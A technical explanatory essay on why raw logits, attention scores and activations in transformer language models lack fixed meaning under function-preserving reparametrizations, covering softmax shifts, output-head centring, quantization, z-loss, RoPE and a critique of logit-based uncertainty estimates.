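# Why raw logits, attention weights and neuron activations have no fixed meaning of their own

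## What telemetry is and when two models compute the same thing

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To get these probabilities, it computes many intermediate values, and software can record any of them while the model runs. These recordings are called telemetry. They include the scores the model gives to candidate tokens, the weights with which it mixes information from different positions in the text, and the values of single units in its layers.

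People record telemetry to learn things that the generated text does not show. They take a high score for the right answer as a sign that the model knows it, and a narrow spread of probabilities (low entropy) as a sign that the model is confident. They read a large attention weight on an earlier word as focus on that word or memory of it. If a single unit has high values on texts about France, they call it the France unit. Such language is well established; for example, a 2019 paper on attention in BERT, an early transformer model, is titled *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal, Levy and Manning, cited in the 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). According to *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), researchers also increasingly describe directions inside language models as emotion, pain or dopamine-like reward signals.

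Two models can return the same probabilities for every possible text and still differ in many of their internal values. Suppose one of these values is 2 in the first model and 20 in the second, and the difference never affects what either model outputs. Then the 2 cannot be evidence of what the first model knows or how sure it is. Which values can differ in this way depends on how the parts of the model are connected.

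### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole computation for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right.

An embedding table gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d runs from several hundred to many thousands. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The hidden state h is the content of the residual stream at one position and one depth. Each step computes an update from h and adds it:

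h_new = h + update(h)

A transformer block does this twice, once with attention and once with an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network).

Before each update a normalisation layer brings the hidden state to a standard size. The common version called LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each coordinate:

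x = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without first subtracting their mean.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the normalised state x at each position into a query q, a key k and a value vector v:

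qₜ = xₜ W_Q,  kₛ = xₛ W_K,  vₛ = xₛ W_V

For position t, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position s up to and including t. Softmax, the function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by their sum, turns these products into attention weights:

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √dₖ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √dₖ)

Here dₖ is the number of coordinates in a query. The attention weights for position t lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The remaining matrix, the output matrix W_O, carries the result back to the residual stream:

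update at t = Σₛ aₜₛ (vₛ W_O)

The vector vₛ W_O is the projected value vector. A layer has many heads, and their updates add up.

The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with an input vector u and an output vector w. A neuron takes the dot product of x with u, passes it through a nonlinear function φ, and adds that multiple of w to the residual stream:

n = φ(x · u),  update = Σ n w, summed over all neurons

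The number n is the neuron's activation. One standard choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

After the last block come one more normalisation and the output head, a matrix W_U with one column for each token in the vocabulary. It produces one score per token, the logit, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

z = x W_U,  pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

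The temperature T is a positive number that the user chooses; higher values flatten the distribution. At T = 1, a token's log probability is its logit minus the log normaliser, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ measures how widely the probability spreads over tokens, in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and log 4, about 1.39 nats, when four tokens share it equally.

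### Changes that leave the outputs alone

Queries and keys affect attention only through their dot product q · k. Suppose a head's queries and keys have one coordinate each, with q = 2 and k = 3 at some pair of positions, so the product is 6. If we multiply W_Q by 10 and divide W_K by 10, the query becomes 20 and the key becomes 0.3, but the product is still 6. All attention weights, updates and output probabilities stay the same.

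With more coordinates there is more room. For any invertible matrix G, replace W_Q by W_Q G and W_K by W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ. Then

q′ · k′ = (q G)(k (G⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = q G G⁻¹ kᵀ = q · k

so G can stretch and shear the queries in any way, provided the keys undergo the opposite change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom among the symmetries of attention. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, a technique called RoPE, which restricts the choice of G. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that enough freedom remains to upset both lengths and angles.

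A change of weights that alters internal numbers but leaves the outputs the same for every input is a reparametrization; some papers call it a gauge freedom. Yao and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let f(θ, x) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x. An invertible map g on the weights preserves the function if

f(g(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x.

Whether two models compute the same thing also depends on what "output" means. If it means the next-token probabilities, adding one constant to all logits leaves the output unchanged. If it means only the most probable token, halving all logits also leaves the output unchanged, although the probabilities change. The stricter definition, the full set of probabilities at a stated temperature, suits most claims about knowledge and confidence because they concern more than the most probable token.

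Wolanowsky and colleagues list many more reparametrizations. One can reorder the neurons of an MLP or the heads of a layer, or renumber the coordinates of the residual stream throughout the model (and in some architectures rotate them). The value and output matrices allow the same kind of change as the query and key matrices, since they too enter only as a product. The list is incomplete, as they point out, because each normalisation layer also allows a rescaling that the next matrix undoes.

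Some changes to a model's weights preserve what it computes only when the weights have particular values. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU neuron whose activation is zero on every input the model can receive. Its output vector can be set to anything without changing what the model computes. This change falls outside the definition above, which requires equality for every θ, so a number could stay the same under all the general reparametrizations of an architecture and still be arbitrary in one trained network.

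An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under a stated set of reparametrizations. That set depends on the architecture and on where the measurement is taken. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, defines invariance for statistics of hidden states and has to allow fewer changes for a model with LayerNorm than for models with RMSNorm. The location matters because the matrix G changes queries and keys but not the residual stream, so it preserves angles between hidden states but not angles between queries.

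There are also limits to how far two equivalent models can differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain non-degeneracy assumptions, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) connects the final-layer representations of models that behave the same. Such a map can change lengths and angles but not whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of texts, so groups that are separable in one model's final layer are also separable in the other's.

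### The test, by way of thermometers

Measurement theorists studied this problem long before transformers existed. Suppose yesterday's temperature was 10 °C and today's is 20 °C. Today's Celsius reading is twice yesterday's, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. If tomorrow reaches 25 °C, the temperature will have risen by 10 degrees and then by 5, so the first rise is twice the second. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. Both results follow from the conversion F = 1.8 C + 32, because taking a difference removes the 32 and dividing one difference by another removes the 1.8.

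Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used this idea to classify scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without spoiling their use. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, also describe absolute scales, which permit no change at all.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A statement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football shirts | these are two different players |
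| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | this mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, Fahrenheit | this rise was twice that rise |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length, weight | this object is twice as heavy |
| Absolute | none | counting | there are seven people in the room |

Suppes and Zinnes use the classification to define which sentences about measured numbers have meaning. By their definition, a sentence has meaning exactly when no permitted change of scale can change whether it is true. In one of their comparisons, it makes no sense to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third day, because a different zero point can reverse the answer, but it does make sense to say that the mean maximum was higher in January than in February. They apply the criterion to the whole statement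 because both statements involve adding temperatures, so a rule against adding numbers on an interval scale would wrongly reject the second.

Reparametrizing a language model, which means changing its weights in a way that leaves its behaviour the same, is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A statement about a number inside the model is well defined only if no reparametrization changes whether it is true. For example, multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 makes "This query vector has length 2" false, so that statement is not well defined. "The dot product of this query and this key is 6" stays true under the same change.

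One objection is that training returns one particular set of weights, not the whole family of equivalent models, so the length of a query in that set is a fact. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that the fact concerns the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that a researcher who wants to claim more must show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. Suppes and Zinnes treat temperature the same way. Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the statement about ratios makes it plainly true or false, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The reply seems right, and it still leaves a use for raw values. An engineer who monitors one frozen model can set an alarm on a raw value, but the alarm level means nothing for another model, or for the same model after a change of weights that no user would notice.

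Karasan's experiments show that a change of coordinates can reverse practical decisions. They concern a score, computed from hidden states, for whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Part of the score depends on the choice of coordinates. Karasan set decision thresholds on five open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using three collections of questions, and then applied five reparametrizations to each model. In checks on ten prompts, the generated tokens stayed the same and log-probabilities moved by less than 0.0001. In the median comparison, 26 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions changed, with a range from none to 44 per cent. A control run with a new random seed and no reparametrization changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores, which use only inner products between hidden states, moved by less than a ten-millionth and separated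 documents with the evidence from those without it about as well as the original score. This is a single-author preprint about one statistic on small models, so the 26 per cent does not carry over to other measurements.

A different objection, from Rosario Freytes's *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026), is that an equal input-output function is only one criterion for calling two computations identical, and that a description of how a computation is organised may need to preserve more. For example, adding a block that changes nothing leaves the function the same but gives the model an extra part, which matters to someone studying its parts. The objection is fair for claims about organisation, but it gives little reason to treat a query's length as meaningful, because stretching the query to length 20 and shrinking the keys to a tenth of their length leaves the query's role exactly the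 same. Raw coordinates could even hide the organisation. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer could carry out a simple algorithm while its coordinates rotate from layer to layer, so that its activations would look disordered although its predictions were right.

### Three faults in a reading

A reading of telemetry can be wrong because the number is arbitrary, meaning that someone can change it without affecting the model's behaviour. The length of a query is one example. Quantities computed from such numbers can have the same problem. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports experiments in which cosine similarities, a common measure of closeness in meaning, changed substantially while the predictions stayed the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain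 conditions, rescaling can put any chosen set of components at the top of a ranking by raw gradient scores, if the components act only through a product of two weight matrices. Gradients with respect to the input do not have this problem, because they depend only on the function. The solution is to replace the arbitrary number with an invariant that serves the same purpose.

Other numbers are stable but incomplete, and attention weights are the main example. Neither the change to queries and keys nor the change to values and outputs affects them, so a statement about an attention weight has a definite truth value under both. But the head multiplies each weight by a projected value vector before adding the result to the residual stream. A position with weight 0.9 and a projected value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a position with weight 0.1 and a projected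 value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Anyone looking only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the head draws mostly on the first position. Entropy is similarly incomplete without the temperature. These numbers are still usable if the missing quantity appears beside them.

A number can also be well defined and complete but mislabelled. A thermometer reading can be exact and still be a poor guide to how cold a person feels in the wind. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that one can well regard their criterion as necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. The same is true of the test with reparametrizations, which can rule out a reading but can't establish that an invariant number should be called "confidence" or "knowledge". That depends on people's concepts as well as on the model, and only experiments can provide evidence about it.

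Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's hidden states. If a probe can tell from the hidden state whether a word is a noun, the model does not necessarily use that distinction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) restates the reasons. A probe can score well by memorising which words are nouns, and even information that is present in the hidden state may play no part in the model's prediction. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

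Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether the evidence supports one interpretation of a measure over its plausible rivals. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* applies this idea to a direction in language models that supposedly tracks valence, the goodness or badness of an outcome. If the direction does track valence, its readout should agree whether the model receives the same change in score as a signed number or as a sentence. The readout should not vary with features unrelated to valence. It should also relate to other quantities as valence would, for instance in how it develops before an outcome that the model can predict.

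## Raw logits before and after a common shift

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so softmax returns the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A second model gives the same tokens the logits 102, 101 and 100. This multiplies each exponential and their sum by e¹⁰⁰, so the probabilities stay the same. The third token has a logit of 0 in the first model and 100 in the second, but a 9 per cent chance in both, so a raw logit does not by itself measure the strength of the evidence for a token.

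The same cancellation works for any list of logits z and any constant c:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

At a fixed temperature, no other change to the logits leaves all the probabilities alone. To see this at T = 1, suppose that two lists z and z′ give the same probabilities, and write Z and Z′ for their sums of exponentials. Taking the logarithm of each probability gives

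zᵢ − log Z = z′ᵢ − log Z′, and so z′ᵢ − zᵢ = log Z′ − log Z.

The right-hand side is the same for every token i, so all logits must have moved by the same amount. The same argument holds at any other fixed temperature, with z/T in place of z. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalent result that a distribution with no zero probabilities determines its logits up to an additive constant.

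Standard implementations of softmax subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow without changing the probabilities. The exponential of 102, for example, is about 2 × 10⁴⁴, more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

### Shifting the output head

A change to the weights can produce such a shift. Write the logit of token i as zᵢ = x · eᵢ, where x is the normalised final hidden state and eᵢ is the token's output vector, its column of W_U. (Many papers store these vectors as rows.) Now choose any vector a with d coordinates and subtract it from every output vector:

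x · (eᵢ − a) = x · eᵢ − x · a

Subtracting the same vector a from every token's output vector eᵢ lowers every logit by x · a, where x is the hidden state, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This holds for every input, so the change is a reparametrization. It is the only one possible in the output head if everything before the head stays fixed and the hidden states span all d dimensions. If two heads give the same probabilities, their logits must differ, for each x, by the same amount on every token. This means x · (e′ᵢ − eᵢ) is the same for every token i. Since the hidden states span all d dimensions, e′ᵢ − eᵢ must be the same vector for every token.

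The offset x · a depends on the context through x, so shifting every output vector by a can change how logits compare across prompts. For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and three tokens, whose output vectors are (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 3). Prompt P gives x = (1, 0) and the logits 2, 1 and 0, while prompt Q gives x = (0, 1) and the logits 3, 3 and 3. Q has the higher top logit, although all three tokens are equally likely on Q and one has probability 0.665 on P. Subtracting a = (0, 3) from each output vector changes no probabilities and leaves the logits on P at 2, 1 and 0, but it lowers those on Q to 0, 0 and 0, so P now has the higher top logit.

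The vector a has d coordinates, so we can choose it to give any offsets to d prompts whose hidden states are linearly independent. In a real head with 3,000-coordinate hidden states, we can put up to 3,000 such prompts in any order by top logit without changing any probability on any text.

Tied embeddings restrict this freedom because the output vectors also serve as the input embedding table. Subtracting a from them changes the vector with which every token enters the residual stream, and this generally changes what the later layers compute. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the old table for the input and storing a separate, shifted copy for the output, which takes more memory. Even without a copy, the embeddings can still be shifted in one direction if the model uses LayerNorm before every layer and before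 the head. Subtracting the same number from all d coordinates of every embedding does not affect the layers, because LayerNorm removes the mean of the coordinates, but it still shifts all the logits by the same amount.

Soft-capping is a stricter limit. Google's Gemma 2, for example, passes each logit through the function

z → s · tanh(z / s)

before softmax, which keeps all logits between −s and s. With the usual s = 30, the logits 2, 1 and 0 hardly change, and the probabilities are still about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. But the logits 102, 101 and 100 become 29.933, 29.929 and 29.924, and the probabilities become 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. A common shift before the cap now changes the predictions, so the zero point of the uncapped logits is no longer arbitrary. To shift the head of a model with soft-capping and keep its predictions, one has to add the offset back before the cap, as Kadav and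 colleagues do for Gemma 4.

### Equivalent heads after rounding to 4 bits

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Engineers often round weights to a few bits each to save memory and time, and two heads that are equivalent before rounding may not be equivalent afterward.

The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, divides each token's output vector into groups of 128 weights. In the 4-bit version that Kadav and colleagues use, the step size is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 7, and every weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Suppose the two largest absolute weights in a group are 0.70, in the first coordinate, and 0.14. The step is 0.10, so 0.14 becomes 0.10, an error of 0.04. If we first subtract 0.35 from the first coordinate of every output vector, the two weights are 0.35 and 0.14, the step is 0.05, and 0.14 becomes 0.15, an error of 0.01. But another token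 may have −0.70 in the first coordinate. The same subtraction turns this into −1.05 and makes the step for that token coarser. The best shift therefore depends on all the tokens and on how often each one matters.

Kadav and colleagues searched for good shifts along one line. They computed the mean output vector μ and subtracted t times μ from every output vector, for 14 values of t between −2 and 8. At t = 0 the head is unchanged, and at t = 1 the mean output vector becomes zero. For each t they rounded the head and compared its predictions with those of the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

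KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the original distribution and q the new one. It is zero when the two agree. They chose t on 16 Wikipedia articles and measured the result on 16 others.

Before rounding, the shifted heads matched the originals to a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁹ or less, which is numerical noise. After rounding, the choice of shift made a large difference for some models. On Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the 4-bit head had a KL divergence of 1.23 at t = 0, 0.81 at t = 1 and 0.35 at t = 4, the value of t that the search selected. A divergence of 1.23 means that the rounded head gives tokens drawn from the original model a probability lower than the original's by a factor of about 3.4, as a geometric average. At 0.35 the factor is about 1.4. The improvement was similar on 26 other articles not used to develop the method, where the divergence fell from 1.20 to 0.35.

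The best offset depends on the model's weights, the rounding method and the text, so the offset has no natural value. XGLM, a multilingual model, did best at t = 1, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did best at −0.5 in several tests and got worse at t = 1. For BLOOM, another multilingual model, the best value was 6 with round-to-nearest and 4 with a rounding method that accounts for the typical size of the hidden states. BLOOM's shifts were selected on English text and did harm on other text. On Arabic sentences, for example, the round-to-nearest divergence rose from 0.52 to 0.88. The shift hardly mattered where rounding had done little damage. For Gemma 3, it changed the divergence only from 0.049 to 0.046. The choice of offset matters for storing the model, but has no bearing on how much evidence the model has for a token.

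The same experiment also shows how poorly raw logits measure damage. One might expect the best head to be the one whose logits move least under rounding. On Phi-4-mini with round-to-nearest, the opposite happened. Going from t = 0 to t = 4 multiplied the squared error in the logits by 2.8, even after removing the part common to all tokens, while the KL divergence fell by about 70 per cent. The explanation is that, for small errors δᵢ in the logits,

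KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼ δⱼ.

This formula excludes any error common to all logits and weights the remaining error by probability. In an analysis with the second rounding method, errors more than doubled on tokens with a probability below one in a million, which together hold about 0.2 per cent of the total probability, and decreased on more likely tokens.

### How the offset gets its value in training

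The training loss for a next token depends only on its probability, so adding the same offset to every logit doesn't change the loss. The gradient for each output vector eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ) x, where yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ sum to 1, so the gradients of all the output vectors sum to zero. Plain gradient descent without weight decay therefore leaves the mean output vector of an untied head at its random initial value.

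Most language models, however, are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. These estimates differ between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel, and the mean output vector μ drifts. The mean logit in any context is x · μ, so the logits can drift too. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, track this drift through long training runs and find that the logits grow more with higher learning rates and longer training. A high average logit can therefore result from the optimiser settings.

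The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but training usually runs in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with a logit of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 is rounded to 128 and the probability drops to 1/11, or 0.091. If all the logits were lower by 128, BF16 would store them as 0.5 and 0 without error.

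Chen and colleagues tested whether such rounding makes training fail. They trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, with a deliberately high learning rate, and varied the precision of the output head. The logits grew under AdamW at every precision. With a 32-bit head, training stayed stable on all five random seeds. With a BF16 head, the loss eventually rose and did not recover, and this happened earlier when the stored weights and the optimiser's records were also in BF16. Because only the precision differed, this is good evidence that rounding makes an otherwise harmless drift harmful. They caution that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models at normal learning rates.

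To prevent such failures, developers hold the logits near a chosen level, and in doing so they settle the offset by convention. The most common method is z-loss, which Google introduced with its PaLM model in 2022. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

L_z = λ (log Z)², usually with λ = 0.0001,

where log Z is the log normaliser. The penalty is smallest when log Z = 0, so in a model that reached this minimum everywhere, raw logits would simply be log-probabilities.

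Output-embedding centring, the proposal of Stollenwerk and colleagues, uses a different convention. After every optimisation step it subtracts the mean output vector from each output vector:

eᵢ* = eᵢ − μ, where μ = (1/V) Σⱼ eⱼ

and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The mean logit x · μ then becomes zero in every context. A softer version, μ-loss, adds the penalty λ μ · μ to the training loss and keeps the mean only near zero. A raw logit in a centred model is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary.

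A third convention, from the model Baichuan 2, penalises the square of the largest logit. If each method reached its target exactly, the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would correspond to the following logits.

| Convention | Target | Logits | What a raw logit then means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2, 1, 0 or 102, 101, 100 or any other shift | log-probability plus an unknown offset |
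| z-loss | log Z = 0 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | log-probability |
| Centring | mean logit = 0 | 1, 0, −1 | log-probability relative to the vocabulary average |
| Penalty on the largest logit | largest logit = 0 | 0, −1, −2 | log-probability relative to the top token |

With a real vocabulary, the two conventions produce logits that differ by more. Stollenwerk and colleagues used 50,304 tokens. If all of them are equally likely, each has a logit of 0 in a centred model and −10.83 in a model at the minimum of z-loss. Their measurements agree with this in direction, since the mean logit was zero with centring and negative with z-loss. Comparing raw logits between two models trained in these ways would therefore mostly show the difference between the conventions.

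Neither convention removes the freedom to shift all logits by a constant. z-loss is a weak penalty that competes with the rest of the training loss, so log Z may not be zero on a given prompt, and anyone who wants to read the logits as log-probabilities has to check that it is. After training, anyone can also undo either convention by shifting the model's head, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

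### Attention scores

Attention weights also come from a softmax, so adding a constant to all the attention scores qₜ · kₛ / √dₖ of one query leaves its attention weights unchanged. The constant can differ from query to query because each query has its own softmax.

Adding one vector b to every key produces such constants:

qₜ · (kₛ + b) = qₜ · kₛ + qₜ · b

The extra term does not depend on s, so in a model without RoPE whose keys include a learned bias vector, that bias has no effect on the outputs. Two copies of the model with quite different biases behave the same. The previous section used a query and a key with a dot product of 6, which no stretching of queries and keys could change. Adding b to the keys does change it. With q = 2 and b = 50, the product rises from 6 to 106, and the products of this query with all other keys also rise by 100. Adding a common vector b to the queries changes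 the weights, because b · kₛ varies with s.

SageAttention, a method for fast attention with 8-bit numbers, subtracts the mean from the keys before rounding them. As with the output head, the shift changes nothing in exact arithmetic but affects the rounding error.

RoPE complicates this, because its rotation angle is proportional to the position. If Rₛ is the rotation for position s, the product becomes

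(qₜ Rₜ) · (kₛ Rₛ) = qₜ · (kₛ Rₛ₋ₜ)

so position enters only through the distance between s and t. Now add b to every key before the rotation. The extra term is qₜ · (b Rₛ₋ₜ), which depends on s, and the shift is no longer common to all positions.

Suppose RoPE rotates vectors by 90 degrees per position, a deliberately fast rate chosen for illustration. Suppose also that the query at position 2 and b are both (1, 0), and leave out the factor √dₖ. At position 2, the added vector points in the same direction as the query and raises the score by 1. At position 1, it is at a right angle to the query and leaves the score unchanged. At position 0, it points the opposite way and lowers the score by 1. If the three scores were equal before, the attention weights change from one third each to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 for positions 0, 1 and 2. A bias on the keys, which has no effect without RoPE, therefore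 makes the head give more weight to nearby positions.

Adding the same vector to every key after the rotation would still leave the attention weights unchanged, so software that adjusts keys at that stage can still add one without effect. A learned bias, however, is added before the rotation, so it would have to differ at each position to cancel. In models that rotate only part of each query and key, a key bias on the unrotated coordinates still has no effect. Even where RoPE prevents a key bias from canceling, adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention weights. A high raw score therefore means little without the other scores for the same query.

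### Differences, centred logits and log-probabilities

Several quantities keep their values under every common shift. The simplest is the difference between two logits in the same context. The log normaliser cancels, so

zᵢ − zⱼ = log(pᵢ / pⱼ).

A difference of 1 between two tokens' logits means that the token with the higher logit is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. The difference between two attention scores gives the ratio of their attention weights in the same way.

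*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to study why language models miscount letters, with prompts such as how many times the letter i occurs in "distribution". It takes the logit of the correct count and subtracts the mean logit of the two most likely wrong answers, so that global shifts of the logits can't distort the result. If the first token in the running example is correct, this gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for one model and 102 − 100.5 = 1.5 for the other. The measure is also a linear function of the final hidden state after normalisation, which makes it easier to divide a prediction among the parts of the model that contributed to it. But it covers only the tokens in the comparison. The logits of two counts can differ by 1.5 whether the counts together have 99 per cent of the probability or only a thousandth of a per cent, in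 which case the model is about to write something else.

Centred logits, which are the logits minus their mean over the vocabulary, use every token's logit and are also linear in that hidden state. One can compute them for any model, even one trained without centring. However, the mean gives every token equal weight, including the thousands with almost no probability. Suppose 25,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 each have a probability of one in a billion, and a change to the model makes each of them a thousand times less likely. Their logits fall by 6.9 relative to the others, the mean falls by 3.45, and the centred logit of the top token rises by 3.45. Its probability rises by at most 0.000025. The centred logit is well defined here, but it greatly exaggerates the change in the prediction.

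Log-probabilities weight the tokens better, because unlikely tokens add almost nothing to the log normaliser. They are a natural choice for a statement about a single token, but computing them requires the logits for the whole vocabulary, and many commercial services return only the most likely tokens. Chen, Cheng and colleagues work with such lists, usually of 50 tokens, and rescale the probabilities in each list to add up to 1. This raises every log-probability in the list by the same amount. If a service returned only the top two of the three tokens in the running example, rescaling would change their probabilities from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269, and their log-probabilities from −0.41 and −1.41 to −0.31 and −1.31, which still differ by 1.

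## Raw logits read as evidence of knowledge

When someone asks a language model to name an American president, many first tokens would be correct. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that Meta's LLaMA-2 gave the most likely of these tokens a probability of only 0.377. When they asked about the future of the universe, the model gave a single hypothesis a high probability. Someone who reads probability as confidence would therefore trust the model more about the future of the universe than about American presidents.

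A low top probability can mean that a model has several good answers or that it has none. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same three answers, a, b and c. One question appears 3 times in a model's training data and the other appears 3,000 times. If the answers are equally common, the model should give each a probability of one third in both cases, but it has much more evidence for the second question. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from several acceptable answers aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from too little data epistemic. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also reports that the entropy of a single next-token distribution cannot separate the two.

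Ma and colleagues propose using raw logits to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Others have adopted their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty); *INSIGHT* (2025), for example, adapts it to robots that must decide when to ask for help. But the only information in the raw logits that softmax removes is their common offset, and a shift of the output head can set this offset to any value without changing the model's probabilities. LogTokU therefore depends on the claim that training stores knowledge in the offset.

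### Dirichlet distributions and counts

The method borrows its formulas from the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter αₖ for each outcome, and the sum of these parameters is the concentration α₀. The average probability of outcome k is αₖ/α₀, and a larger α₀ means less variation around that average. With parameters 1, 1 and 1, each outcome has an average probability of one third and a standard deviation of 0.24. With 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.009. If the parameters are counts of past cases, the standard deviation is smaller because there are 3,000 cases instead of 3.

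Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir built a training method on this idea in 2018 and called it evidential deep learning. In the version that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes, the network has no softmax. Each class has a parameter α = ReLU(z) + 1, where z is its logit, and the predicted probability is α/α₀. The training loss includes a term that pushes the evidence toward zero on examples the network gets wrong.

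Adding the same amount to every logit changes the predictions and the loss in such a network. The logits 20 and 18 give the probabilities 0.525 and 0.475, while 30 and 28 give 0.517 and 0.483. The designer still partly decides how large the evidence becomes. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the loss in which the target for each training example is a Dirichlet distribution with the parameter ν for the right class and 1 for every other class. The designer chooses ν, often around 10,000.

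LogTokU keeps the Dirichlet formulas but applies them to ordinary language models, whose training used softmax and the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the token that came next. It takes the K tokens with the largest logits, uses each logit directly as αₖ, and computes the epistemic uncertainty

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

and the aleatoric uncertainty

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. AU is the average entropy of the probability lists that the Dirichlet distribution generates.

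Ma and colleagues interpret AU and EU together. If both are high, the model lacks knowledge and no token stands out. If both are low, it is confident in one token, as in the fixed phrase "has been". High AU with low EU is supposed to mean that the model knows several suitable tokens, for instance where a word would fit as well as a comma. Low AU with high EU is supposed to mean that the model suggests a token without the knowledge to support it, as when a medical answer repeats the name of a drug it has already mentioned.

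### The formula applied to equivalent logits

Ma and colleagues themselves point out that the logits [20, 18] and [30, 28] both give the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Their formula gives

EU is 2 / (21 + 19) = 0.05 for the first pair and 2 / (31 + 29) ≈ 0.033 for the second.

The epistemic uncertainty (EU) falls by a third although the prediction is the same. If the two logits are shifted down until they equal the log-probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13, EU becomes 2 / (0.87 − 1.13), or about −7.9, which makes no sense as an amount of uncertainty. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by replacing negative logits with zero. But log-probabilities are never positive, so a model whose logits were log-probabilities would then have an EU of exactly 1, the maximum, on every prompt. The z-loss penalty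 pushes a model's logits toward log-probabilities.

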